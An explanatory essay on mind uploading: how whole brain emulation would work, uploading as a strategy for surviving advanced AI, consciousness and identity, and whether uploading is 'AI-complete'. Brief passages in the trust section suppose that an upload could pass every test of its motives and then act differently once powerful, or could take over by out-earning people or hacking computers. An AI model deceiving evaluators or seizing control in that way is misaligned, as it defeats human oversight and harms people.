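# Does Mind Uploading Require General Artificial Intelligence?

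## What is mind uploading, and what steps would it take?

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from the biological brain to another substrate, so that the mind continues there. A substrate is the physical material that carries a mind's processes, which is neurons in humans and computer chips in most proposals. *Feasible Mind Uploading* (2014) describes the aim as making individual human minds "independent of a single substrate". Nobody has uploaded a human mind or even a mouse's, and it may turn out to be impossible. Still, the proposal is specific enough to break into steps and assess how hard each one is.

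The most discussed method of mind uploading is whole brain emulation, which means building a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The two terms can differ in meaning, although many writers use them interchangeably. A model could behave exactly like someone's brain, and it would still be unclear whether that person had survived or had died and left a very good copy behind. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher Chalmers (2014) divides this worry into whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. He leans towards yes on both, but would still hesitate before a procedure that destroys the original brain.

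Efforts to treat mind uploading as an engineering problem go back to a two-day workshop in May 2007, when the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford invited experts in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology to work out what an emulation would need. In the resulting roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) divided the job into three capabilities: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan to build a software model, and running the model. They called the roadmap a first draft, and said that a proposal for an untested technology should list its uncertainties and experiments that could reduce them. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) revisited the subject in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and kept the roadmap's central definitions.

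### What there is to copy

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons and, if the input is strong enough, usually sends out a brief electrical pulse, called a spike. A synapse is a junction where one neuron signals to another. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Neurons and synapses change with experience, which neuroscientists call plasticity, and learning and memory depend on it. A connectome records a brain at one moment, so an upload that runs over time also needs the rules that govern how its neurons and synapses change.

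The human brain is usually said to have about 86 billion neurons. That figure comes from a 2009 study of only four men's brains, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that four brains can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same counting method, found an average of about 67 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group ran the later study, still defends the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). The dispute hardly matters for uploading, because a brain of 70 billion neurons is about as hard to copy as one of 95 billion. Either has far more neurons than the roundworm *C. elegans*, with roughly 300, an adult fruit fly, with 140,000, or a mouse, with 70 million.

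The number of synapses is less certain. A common textbook figure is 100 trillion for the whole brain, but *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) cites another source that puts 150 trillion in the neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer) alone. Estimates of synapses per neuron range from 1,000 to 30,000. Nowinski multiplies the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron, then halves the result because each synapse belongs to two neurons. For 86 billion neurons, that gives between 43 trillion and about 1.3 quadrillion synapses, a thirtyfold range in how many an upload would have to reproduce correctly.

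### Simulation and emulation

A large language model trained on a person's diary picks up the diarist's writing style and opinions, and may fool the diarist's friends. But if a friend asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make something up. A true emulation of the diarist's brain would recall the memory, or report that there isn't one.

Zanichelli and colleagues use this case to explain a distinction they take from Sandberg and Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing its internal processes, while an emulation matches them because it implements the same internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail. The diary model fails because a diary contains far less information than its writer's brain, so many different brains could have produced the same diary. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*,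 a companion for lay readers, Schons likewise classes today's large language models as simulations because they imitate what people write but share almost nothing with the brain processes that produce it.

Software that emulates an old computer reproduces what the processor and memory do and ignores the electronics underneath. Brain emulation assumes that brains also have a level below which the details stop mattering. If they don't, Sandberg and Bostrom concede, whole brain emulation is infeasible. An informal poll at the 2007 workshop put the likely level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track chemical concentrations inside parts of each neuron.

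How much would a model need before it deserved the name? The report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives five conditions for a "minimal brain emulation". The model must

- cover approximately all the neurons,
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses,
- include a diversity of cell types,
- represent each neuron as at least a "point neuron", a unit that sums its inputs and fires but has no internal shape,
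- run at the timescale of neuronal spiking.

Even the meaning of "approximately all" is unsettled. The website's threshold is 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, while the full report's is 90% of neurons.

A model that meets these conditions is a candidate, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that it is not necessarily accurate. The website's list also omits plasticity, so a model could meet every condition and still be unable to learn. Schons's working definition of a "biologically faithful" emulation adds the growth and pruning of connections, interacting systems of chemical signals and a virtual body. Uploading needs something closer to this stricter standard. Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish an emulation that behaves and learns like a typical human from one that keeps most of a particular human's memories and skills. The first would be a remarkable achievement, but uploading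 requires the second because its purpose is to preserve a particular person.

### Three routes

One way to upload a mind would be to preserve a brain, scan its structure layer by layer, load the result into a model of how neurons behave, and run the copy. This destroys the original brain. A scanner that could read every synapse in a living head would leave the brain intact, but Chalmers did not foresee such technology soon, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought its prospects were poor. Chalmers reports a widespread view that destructive scanning may be the first kind of uploading to become feasible.

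Gradual replacement would keep the person awake, or at least alive, throughout. In Chalmers's version, a tiny device attaches itself to a single neuron, learns to simulate it, and takes its place once the simulation is good enough. This repeats until no biological neurons remain. Chalmers considers this the safest form of uploading, since there is no point at which one person stops and another starts. It looks much less practical as engineering, because the devices would have to read a living, changing brain and connect to it seamlessly, at a scale below a thousandth of a millimetre. Sandberg and Bostrom also argue that any technology able to do this could scan a brain by taking it apart, which is easier. That argument seems hard to refute, so gradual replacement probably would not come first, even if people would prefer it.

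The remaining route is to reconstruct a person without the brain, from records such as writings, video, medical data and the testimony of friends. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt this would work because the records would contain too little information. A brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, distributed among some 10^22 possible connections between neurons, while a recording of a whole lifetime would hold less than 2 × 10^14 bits. Identifying the two neurons at each synapse would take about 73 bits without compression, or roughly 7 × 10^15 bits in total, some 35 times the lifetime record. Chalmers is more hopeful because human brains are alike in many ways, so a superintelligent AI might infer much of the structure from limited evidence. That seems right, but shared structure wouldn't help recover a private memory that left no trace in any record, and the result might well be another diary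 model, built from better records.

Most technical work therefore concerns scanning, and the brain emulation literature is largely about how to do it.

### From a preserved brain to a running copy

The scanning route has five steps: preserve the brain, image it, trace the wiring, fit a functional model, and run and test the result.

Preservation comes first because brain tissue decays. Researchers fix the brain with chemicals after death to hold its structure in place, then remove it and cut it into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Losing a slice means losing the connections that ran through it. Neuroscientists do this work routinely with small samples, but a whole human brain is harder, as Sandberg and Bostrom note, because it is far larger and much less damage is acceptable.

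Next, microscopes photograph every slice. The thinnest nerve fibres are around 50 nanometres across, so researchers usually use electron microscopes, which can show individual synapses. But these mostly cannot show which molecules are present, and those help determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until light microscopes can resolve the synapses, and it preserves molecular labels. At the scale of a human brain, time, money and data storage all become obstacles.

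The next step is to turn the images into a wiring diagram, called a connectome. Software aligns the slices and follows each neuron from one to the next. It sometimes splits one neuron into two or merges two into one, so people have to find and correct the errors, a job called proofreading. Researchers have complete connectomes for the roundworm and the adult fruit fly, but nothing close to complete for any mammal.

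A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each affects the next, how each responds to its input, or how all of this changes with experience. Simulating a brain also requires a functional model, which supplies those rules. Modellers prefer to adjust the model until its activity matches recordings of living neurons. Without recordings, they must infer the rules from structure, which Zanichelli and colleagues say leaves much of the model unconstrained. This is a problem for uploading because recordings from living human brains come only from clinical settings and cover tiny volumes.

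The final step is to run the model, preferably with a simulated body and surroundings, and test whether it behaves like the original animal and predicts brain activity that the modellers held back during fitting. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose that functional tests should also guide the choice of which biological details to keep. For a human upload, Sandberg and Bostrom imagine a personalised Turing test, in which people who knew the original try to tell the two apart. This test is demanding, but it checks only outward behaviour, so a sufficiently good simulation might pass it too.

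Work on the fruit fly illustrates the last two steps. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) used a fly connectome to build a model of more than 127,400 neurons, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe in detail. They fitted only one number, which sets how strongly all the synapses act. To choose it, they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and adjusted the number until a neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube fired at about 80% of its maximum. They then checked 164 of the model's predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, against experiments on real flies, and 91% were correct.

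That is remarkable for a model with one fitted number, and it is decent evidence that wiring alone explains a lot. But the model is still far from an uploaded fly. Its neurons stay silent unless something stimulates them, and it leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons and most of the chemical signals that alter how circuits behave. It covers about 91% of the fly's neurons, which meets the report's threshold but not the website's. Nobody tested whether it remembered anything that had happened to that particular fly. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* lists the parts that any viable emulation would need, including plasticity, and reports that no existing model of any animal has them all.

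### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

This work already uses narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, to trace neurons through images. General AI, or AGI, would be able to do most or all of the cognitive work that humans can, including designing the experiments and working out why a model had failed. A superintelligence would greatly exceed humans in nearly all cognitive work. In a 1965 passage quoted in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), the statistician I. J. Good defined a similar "ultraintelligent machine" and argued that it could design better machines, because designing machines is itself cognitive work.

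Some people propose uploading as a way for humans to survive such AI. Others reply that uploading is "AI-complete", roughly as hard as building general AI, and so would arrive too late to help. Could humans complete all five steps for a human brain with narrow AI tools, or does some part of the work need general AI?

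## How could uploading let people survive advanced AI?

Whether uploading would arrive too late, as critics object, depends on what the uploads are for. Proponents have at least four plans. In one, people become digital to keep up with AI. In another, uploaded scientists work at high speed on making AI safe. A third, more ambitious plan is to improve an upload step by step until it becomes a superintelligence with human values. The fourth is to create emulations before any other general AI, so that whatever comes next starts from human minds.

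### Keeping up with AI

Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, aims to emulate human brains. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* quotes its slogan: "Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence." Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, explained the reasoning in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), which announced a digital fly that falls well short of an upload. On the current path, Andregg argues, a few labs build opaque AI systems and everyone else hopes the systems are aligned, meaning that their goals match what people want. An accurate upload would start out with a particular person's values, memories and relationships. It could also run faster than the original brain, because transistors are a billion times faster than neurons.

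The speed of transistors is weak evidence that an upload would run faster than the original person. Simulating one neuron takes a very large number of transistor operations, so an upload could easily run slower. An upload of one person is also aligned with that person, so it could still be a danger to people whom that person dislikes.

The neuroscientist Randal Koene reached a similar plan through an evolutionary argument. He thinks that nobody knows how to build a friendly superintelligence, and that an AI that learns and adapts could not keep a fixed friendly goal. Humans already live in a balance among minds of similar ability, and Koene wants them to upload so that such a balance can continue once machines are smarter than brains. The roboticist Hans Moravec also thought uploading could help humans keep up, but he expected it to come after general AI. He predicted that AI systems native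 to computers would outcompete uploads unless the uploads changed so much that they were no longer recognisably human.

Keeping up doesn't strictly require uploading to come first. People could upload later if AI had left them alive, free and able to pay for computers. But they would already have survived without uploading, which would only improve their position. Koene's balance does require uploads by the time AI overtakes humans, because without them there would be nothing to balance the AI.

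### Running researchers faster

In 2023 the researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, presented a plan that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding (the microscopes alone would cost over $100 billion). In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion from the same year, the organiser, jacobjacob, observes that people who worry about AI usually want either to slow AI down or to make alignment research more productive. Uploading would add the option of running the same alignment researchers faster.

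For this to work, the uploads must arrive while people can still control AI, think well above human speed, and be able to do original research. The last requirement is a problem because, as davidad wrote in the comments, any process known so far would probably produce uploads that cannot learn or form memories. The discussion compares them to H.M., a patient who could no longer form new memories after brain surgery.

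The commenters imagined uploading a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad on the way into the exam. Even if the copy couldn't form lasting memories, it might do about as well as the original, since most of the learning happened in the months before. But alignment research is more like those months of learning than the exam. One commenter argued that a copy of the string theorist Edward Witten that couldn't build new knowledge on top of new knowledge would still know a lot of string theory, but wouldn't write groundbreaking papers as Witten does. Uploads like this might be enough if people could split hard research into many small tasks that don't need lasting memory. davidad was very unsure whether that is possible, and had already stopped pursuing uploading, partly from a belief that even uploads that could form lasting memories would not save the world.

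It is also uncertain how fast an upload could run. One critic in the discussion estimated that an upload able to talk as fast as a chatbot would need 300,000 times the computing power of GPT-4, a leading AI model at the time, and that the machine would cost around $3 billion even with specialised chips. Several numbers in this estimate are guesses, so it could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Still, the critic's test is a good one: an upload is worth running only if it gets more done than the human researchers the same money could hire.

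Running uploads faster would give them more time to work on alignment, but time may not be enough. One commenter thought that a community of ordinary researchers could solve alignment in a hundred years, if it can be solved at all. Another guessed that they would settle on a solution that sounded right, and that everyone would die when they relied on it. Nobody can check either guess, but if the second is right, the uploads would have to be smarter as well as faster.

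### Improving an upload into a superintelligence

*Everything and More*, a philosophy paper on emulation, opens with the hopes people have attached to it, including superintelligence and immortality. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, go further and call superintelligence the inevitable result. They therefore think it matters enormously who is uploaded first, and compare the choice to deciding what sort of god to have. Their ideal candidate is a contented volunteer between 21 and 65 who cares about other people's welfare and has little interest in power. They would exclude the project's staff and their families, and advise against choosing the person by popular election.

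This case for inevitability relies partly on the claim that an upload would have a perfect memory. That conflicts with the assumption that the upload is indistinguishable from the original brain, because a faithful copy of a forgetful person would also forget things.

Making an upload smarter would take deliberate work. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon compares the brain to spaghetti code, software so tangled that it is hard to change one part without breaking another. Researchers could still test variations on copies, keep whichever worked, and spread it to every computer at once. Salamon warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman.

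This plan therefore needs a way to check that the person's values have survived each change. Chalmers thinks a person could survive enhancement, even to a completely different mental architecture, if each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. That may be enough for survival, but it seems too weak for safety, because a hundred small changes, each of which the upload accepts at the time, could produce a mind the original person would have dreaded.

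The upload would have to become superintelligent before any other AI did. Other general AI could exist first, as long as it stayed near human level for long enough.

### Getting emulations first

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson assumes that emulations are the first human-level AI and works out what kind of society they would create. Hanson, who advises Eon, wrote the book more as a forecast than as a safety plan. Salamon tentatively concludes that people would be safer if emulation came first.

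Suppose one country is four years ahead in an arms race, as the United States was with the nuclear bomb. If it gets emulations first and can run them a thousand times faster than people, its emulated researchers would have 4,000 years of thinking time to design safety measures. The country could also test the same person repeatedly from the same saved state, and place copies in roles where their behaviour is very predictable. Computers would seem slower to the emulated researchers, which Salamon counts as an advantage because they could follow their AI experiments more closely.

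However, the 4,000 years are years of thought, and a test that takes a month of computer time would still take a month. Salamon also accepts that a world of emulations would not last. If human researchers can design general AI, emulated ones can do it faster, so the period ends with another kind of AI or a permanent halt to the research. Under this plan, emulation puts people in a better position to build AI, but they would still have to build it safely.

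Salamon is least sure whether anyone can make emulation come first. Emulation needs faster computers, better brain imaging and more computational neuroscience, and progress in all three would also speed up AI that works like a brain. A push for emulation could therefore hasten the AI it was meant to precede. Salamon also raises the possibility of using a partly controlled general AI to create emulations, which would then build more advanced AI. Emulation would no longer come first, but this approach might keep some of the benefits.

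| Plan | What must be true | Must uploading come before other general AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep up with AI | Uploads can match AI, and AI leaves people alive and able to run them | No, if AI is already safe to live with; roughly yes, if people need uploads to keep AI in check |
| Run researchers faster | Uploads can do original research, and more thinking time would solve alignment | Not strictly, but it must come before AI that people cannot control |
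| Improve an upload into a superintelligence | Human values survive every change, and the right person goes first | Not strictly, but the upload must get there before any other superintelligence |
| Get emulations first | The work doesn't speed up other AI even more, and someone uses the lead for safety | Yes, by definition |

The plan to get emulations first is the only one that automatically fails if another general AI arrives sooner. Running uploaded researchers faster or improving an upload could still work if there is enough time between the arrival of general AI and that of an AI too powerful to stop.

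### Could people trust an upload?

All these plans assume that an upload would be safer than an AI trained from scratch, because it would start with human values and think roughly like a human. Participants in the davidad discussion worried that an emulation might be only "humanish", seeming human while working differently inside. An AI that had only learned to predict brain activity could easily be like this, and might behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Copying the brain's structure makes this problem less likely, and researchers could check whether an emulation's responses have the same causes as a living brain's. This is a good answer for accurate emulations, but the first uploads would probably be inaccurate, and nobody has much experience with how slightly flawed copies of human minds behave.

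Even a perfect upload would only be as good as the person copied. Many people have abused far less power than a superintelligence would have. A kind person could be dangerous too, because anyone who acts with enormous power for millions of subjective years has many chances to make a fatal mistake.

Defenders of uploading can reply that greater intelligence would make mistakes rarer, and that uploading many different people would stop any one of them from dominating. Intelligence helps prevent accidents, but it doesn't fix bad motives. Uploading many people might help with both, as long as no one gets far ahead. That could be hard to ensure, because one person's copies could quickly outnumber everyone else. Salamon worries that these copies might take over by out-earning everyone or hacking their computers. An upload still seems safer than an AI with unknown goals, but that isn't enough reason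 to trust it with unlimited power.

A digital person would also depend on whoever controls the hardware. The owner could switch the upload off, copy it without asking, or keep it in misery. Salamon describes saving someone at a moment of peak productivity and rebooting from that point whenever the productivity fades. A dictator could use the same method to stop people's goals from changing. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, note that this danger might worry people more if they believe an upload really would be them.

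Laws could give uploads rights, and governments could inspect large computers for abuse, which they might want to do anyway if uploaded criminals could run on them at high speed. These protections might work well against human owners but would do little against a hostile AI that had taken over the data centres. In that case, uploading would have moved people to where the AI was strongest.

### Would an upload be conscious?

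Uploaded alignment researchers could protect everyone else even if the uploads were not conscious and were not the same people as the originals. But anyone who hopes to survive by being uploaded needs the upload to be conscious and to be the same person as the original.

Biological theorists of consciousness hold that only living things can be conscious, so an upload could not be, however much it behaved like a human. On this view, a simulated brain is no more conscious than a simulated rainstorm is wet. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Chalmers sides with the functionalists. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could give rise to consciousness, but argues that nobody knows how neurons do it either, and that no known difference between the two would explain why only one of them can.

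In Chalmers's main argument, electronic parts gradually replace a person's neurons. If each part responds to every input exactly as the neuron it replaced did, the person's behaviour never changes, so they still report being conscious at every stage. If the finished silicon brain is not conscious, consciousness must have vanished during the replacement, either suddenly or gradually.

- If it vanished suddenly, a single neuron made the difference between a full mental life and none. One could then replace that neuron in ten smaller pieces and ask which piece did it.
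- If it faded, there would be a stage at which the person saw only in black and white, say, while sincerely insisting that colours looked as bright as ever.

Chalmers considers replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with parts that function the same way. He finds it so implausible that consciousness would suddenly disappear or gradually fade that he thinks it most likely stays throughout. If so, a good enough simulation of a conscious brain is also conscious, just as a simulation of a computer is itself a computer, even though a simulation of something wet isn't wet.

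The argument is strong, but it assumes that electronic parts can copy a neuron's behaviour perfectly, which would be impossible if neurons did something no computer can compute. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology can also accept that experience would fade as the neurons were replaced. The new parts reproduce every cause of the person's speech, so the person would go on praising the colours even if they no longer experienced them. This is strange but not contradictory. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which is sceptical of machine consciousness, lists gradual replacement as a common challenge to non-physicalist theories of mind, so sceptics evidently think it needs an answer.

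Expert opinion leans toward Chalmers's view. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts how likely it is that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle. The median answer was 90%, and the most common was 100%. According to Gizmodo, Eon goes further and believes that a perfect simulation of a human brain would be conscious. But an expert could be certain that some computer system could have subjective experience and still doubt that a particular upload does.

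### Would it be the same person?

Chalmers uses the case of an identical twin to show that an upload could be fully conscious and still be a new person. A twin whose brain matched yours molecule for molecule would have the same kind of experiences as you but would still be someone else, so you would be dead if someone killed you and spared the twin.

Suppose a machine scans Dave without harming him and starts a digital copy. Most people would say that the biological one is still Dave, with his house and friends, and that the other is a copy. If so, it is unclear why killing the biological Dave would make the copy Dave.

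One reply is that a person continues as their closest successor, which would be the copy once the original is gone. That makes Dave's survival depend on what happened to somebody else. Chalmers prefers a reply based on the philosopher Derek Parfit's case in which surgeons put the two halves of one person's brain into different bodies. Neither resulting person is strictly identical to the original, but both stand in the relation to the original that matters for survival. Dave could likewise survive as both the original and the copy.

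Gradual replacement suggests that people could survive uploading. If 1% of Dave's brain were replaced each month for 100 months, it would be hard to name a month in which he died. If replacing one neuron could kill a person, then ordinary cell death might be killing people all the time. Chalmers sees no obvious point at which survival would turn into death if the replacement took hours, minutes or seconds instead, and the limit is replacing the whole brain at once. He thinks the best objection to extending the argument that far is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose owners replace it plank by plank is still the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch arguably isn't. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading.

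The philosopher Susan Schneider is more pessimistic and has warned that people who try to merge with AI may die in the attempt. She and Joseph Corabi argued in a paper that an uploaded person would have to move from brain to computer without passing through the space between, which is unlike how people normally move.

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, answer that gradual replacement also involves many such leaps. Each artificial neuron sits tens of micrometres from the one it replaces and takes over its job without anything crossing the gap. Across a whole brain, these leaps add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. Gradual replacement is also not very gradual, since finishing in 100 days would mean replacing about 10,000 neurons every second.

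Their argument has two steps. If distance doesn't matter, scanning a brain and building the copy across the room is no worse than replacing every neuron in place at once. If speed doesn't matter, replacing them all at once is no worse than replacing them slowly. They stipulate that all three procedures produce the same brain, down to the last atom, so any limit on distance or speed would be arbitrary.

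Distance and speed seem like poor reasons to say that a person survives one procedure but not the other. But this only shows that the procedures have the same outcome, and both could be fatal. The argument also considers only the end result, while for some things history matters too. A perfect forgery of a painting is still a forgery. If people are like paintings in this way, one of two identical brains could be Dave and the other not. Wiley and Koene would object that nobody could detect this difference, so the simpler theory leaves it out. That is a reasonable rule for choosing theories, though it may not reassure someone about to have their brain sliced for uploading.

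### What people who preserve brains think

Some people have to take a position on this now because they work in biostasis, which means preserving people after legal death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Between April and June 2025, McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 of these practitioners to answer a questionnaire, and 22 did. It asked them to imagine whole brain emulation, done as well as possible, as a way to revive themselves. (Those with no interest in preservation were to answer for someone who had signed up.)

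Sixteen of the 22 (73%) at least leaned towards expecting that it would be revival and that their experience would continue, including 13 (59%) who mostly or fully expected this. One was unsure, and five (23%) at least leaned against, including four who mostly or fully expected that it would not be revival. On average, they gave a 62% probability that emulation would someday be technically able to revive people who had been preserved by 2025.

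This is a tiny sample of people who chose to work in the field, and the organisers found them through a biostasis conference and their own contacts. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge the selection bias. They also cite an earlier survey of people interested in cryonics, about half of whom thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. Philosophers are split on a closely related case, a teleporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. In a 2009 survey, 38% favoured calling it survival and 31% death. In another survey about a decade later, the figures were 35% and 40%.

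### Which doubts could more intelligence settle?

Experiments could answer some of these questions, such as whether an upload learns, whether it still recognises old friends, how its values shift as researchers enhance it, and whether it needs a copy of its original body. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a dispute over the body between people who think its particular chemistry matters to identity and people who think memory and personality are in the brain, so any working body would do once the brain adapts. Smarter researchers, human or artificial, would presumably answer these questions sooner.

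More intelligence would help less with establishing trust. It could lead to better tests of an upload's motives, but a clever upload might pass them all and still change its behaviour once it had real power. Greater intelligence could also help in designing hardware that protects the uploaded people running on it, but the hardware's owners would still have to agree to install it.

A better theory of consciousness might settle whether living cells do something essential that chips cannot. Chalmers doubts that physical facts alone would be enough. Someone could know all the physics of colour vision and still not know what seeing red is like, and no instrument detects consciousness directly. One respondent to the biostasis survey pointed out that asking the uploads wouldn't help. A faithful copy of someone enthusiastic about uploading would still be enthusiastic, and a copy of a sceptic would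 be distressed to learn that it was running on a computer.

Personal identity may be an even harder problem. The thought experiment about the two Daves supplies all the physical facts, and people who agree that both Daves are conscious can still disagree about which one is Dave. A superintelligence might find a new argument or show that the question is confused, but otherwise it would have no further fact to discover. Chalmers expects most people to stop worrying once their friends and relatives have uploaded and seem normal, but accurate copies would seem normal even if the originals had died.

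## What does "AI-complete" mean, and does uploading fit the definition?

A task is AI-complete, roughly, if solving it would amount to solving artificial intelligence as a whole. In the 2012 conference paper *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, Yampolskiy traces the term to Fanya Montalvo in the 1980s. By 1991 it had an entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang. According to that entry, solving an AI-complete problem "presupposes" creating a human-level intelligence, and such a problem is "in other words, just too hard".

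The word "presupposes" could mean that human-level AI has to come first, or only that anyone who had the solution would thereby have human-level AI. Most of the confusion about whether uploading is AI-complete comes from mixing up these two meanings.

### Reductions and NP-completeness

The term "AI-complete" is modeled on "NP-complete", which comes from the branch of computer science that studies how difficult problems are to solve. Researchers in that field compare problems using reductions. Reducing problem A to problem B means showing that anyone who could solve B could also solve A with little extra work.

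Suppose the multiplication key on a calculator is broken, but the key that squares numbers still works. To multiply 7 by 5, you can square their sum (144), subtract the square of each number (49 and 25), and halve what is left (70) to get 35. This works for any two numbers, because ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²)/2. So multiplication reduces to squaring, and squaring can't be much easier than multiplication, because any easy way of squaring would also give you an easy way of multiplying.

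NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are slow to find. It may take a very long time to find a route through 500 towns that is shorter than some limit, but anyone can add up the length of a proposed route. "Quick" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP itself. A quick method for any NP-complete problem would give a quick method for every problem in NP.

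An NP-hard problem can be much harder than an NP-complete one. The halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop, is NP-hard, and no algorithm can solve it. "Hard" sets a minimum difficulty, while "complete" also sets a maximum. Similarly, an AI-hard task is at least as hard as general intelligence, and an AI-complete task is an AI-hard task that general intelligence could solve.

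### Yampolskiy's definitions

To make this precise, Yampolskiy replaces NP with the set of problems that humans can solve. He imagines a "Human Oracle", a function that takes in a string of data and can compute anything that at least some human mind could compute. An "AI problem" is any problem the Human Oracle can solve. The definitions are then:

- A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem, and some polynomial-time algorithm can convert any other AI problem into it.
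- A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it in polynomial time.
- A problem is AI-easy if an ordinary computer could solve it in polynomial time with the help of an oracle for some AI problem.

Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, in which a machine has to answer questions so well that people can't tell it from a human. To prove it AI-complete, Yampolskiy first notes that humans can pass the test, which makes it an AI problem. Since the examiner may ask anything, any problem humans can solve can also become a question in the test, with its solution as the expected answer. Yampolskiy then reduces the Turing test to question answering. Question answering in turn reduces to speech understanding, because text-to-speech software can turn a written question into a spoken one. Chess doesn't qualify, because a chessboard has too few positions to encode an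 arbitrary question.

This proof is looser than proofs in complexity theory usually are. An ordinary person asked to prove a difficult theorem will say they have no idea, and a machine that imitates ordinary people will say the same. That machine could pass the test without being able to solve most of the problems that some human can solve. The proof only works if the examiner expects the best human answer to every question, a standard no actual human would meet.

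### Is uploading AI-hard?

Yampolskiy does not classify uploading, and nobody else seems to have run it through these definitions, but it isn't difficult to try.

A machine that could upload any human brain and run the result could pass a Turing test. It would upload somebody who speaks the examiner's language, give the upload each question, and send back the replies. If the upload behaves identically to the original brain, as Feygin and colleagues assume, its answers would be exactly those a human would give. The Turing test therefore reduces to uploading, and if the Turing test is AI-complete, uploading is AI-hard. The machine also wouldn't be limited to what an ordinary person knows, since it could upload a mathematician for the theorem and a plumber for the boiler.

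The reduction requires an upload that runs fast enough to hold a conversation, has some way to read and reply, and remembers how the conversation started. The first uploads might lack that memory. But these are modest requirements for anything that deserves to be called an uploaded person, so I think it's fair to call uploading AI-hard in Yampolskiy's sense.

To be AI-complete, uploading must also be something the Human Oracle could do, and nobody has shown that humans could do it. Programming is a close parallel. Yampolskiy classes it as AI-hard because a machine that could write any program from a plain description could write one that passes the Turing test. But he does not count it as AI-complete, because some programming assignments may be beyond humans, such as "Write a program to pass Turing Test". Language models have since passed some versions of the test, so human programmers evidently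 could write such a program, given enough data and computers. Nobody knew that in 2012. Uploading may be in the same position now, or it may be beyond human ability.

The definition also allows the humans almost no help from computers. Yampolskiy lets a computer only convert data into a form that people can use, such as by playing a video file, since a human with a computer is more capable than a human without one. Humans calculate too slowly to work through trillions of synapses by hand, so on a strict reading uploading isn't AI-complete. The more useful category is AI-easy, which allows an ordinary computer to consult human intelligence for steps it can't do itself. This is roughly how a neuroscience lab works. So someone who thinks humans could achieve uploading with ordinary software is claiming something close to "uploading is AI-easy", which is compatible with its being AI-hard.

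None of these categories covers physical work. The Human Oracle receives a string and returns a string, whereas uploading starts with a physical brain. According to the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, hundreds of scientists, various AI tools and a worldwide community of proofreaders took six years to map a fly's brain, which is about the size of a poppy seed. Much of that work was computation, but people also had to prepare the tissue and run the microscopes. Even a program that could outthink every human would need people or machines to do the physical work.

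The finished upload can answer any question, but most of the steps that lead to it can't be used that way. Tracing neurons, for example, means working out which neuron a fragment of nerve fibre belongs to, and "What did you think of the film?" can't be encoded as a question of that kind. By the reasoning that rules out chess, tracing isn't AI-hard, however tedious it may be. Research that has no fixed form is more likely to be AI-hard. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, one participant imagined a simulation that disagrees with the living tissue even after researchers have checked everything they can think of, and said that working out what is missing raises "human level (or beyond) intelligence questions".

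### What happened to other AI-complete tasks?

The label has a mixed record. The Jargon File's examples were human-level vision and language understanding, and it noted that every attempt so far had failed. In 2012, Yampolskiy listed published conjectures that machine translation, foreign policy and dreaming were AI-complete. Computers now do several of the tasks on these lists, though not always with the general intelligence that the label implies they need.

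IBM's Watson, a narrow AI built to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had already done remarkably well against human champions when Yampolskiy wrote. He therefore restricted the AI-complete version of question answering to conversations in which a question can depend on earlier ones. Watson solved the version with stand-alone questions. Chatbots that now handle the conversational version are based on large language models, which also write poems and explain tax forms.

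Machine translation developed similarly. Software that only translated was good enough for menus and web pages long before chatbots became popular, but it made mistakes where the meaning depended on knowledge of the world. Language models handle those cases better because they have acquired much of that knowledge.

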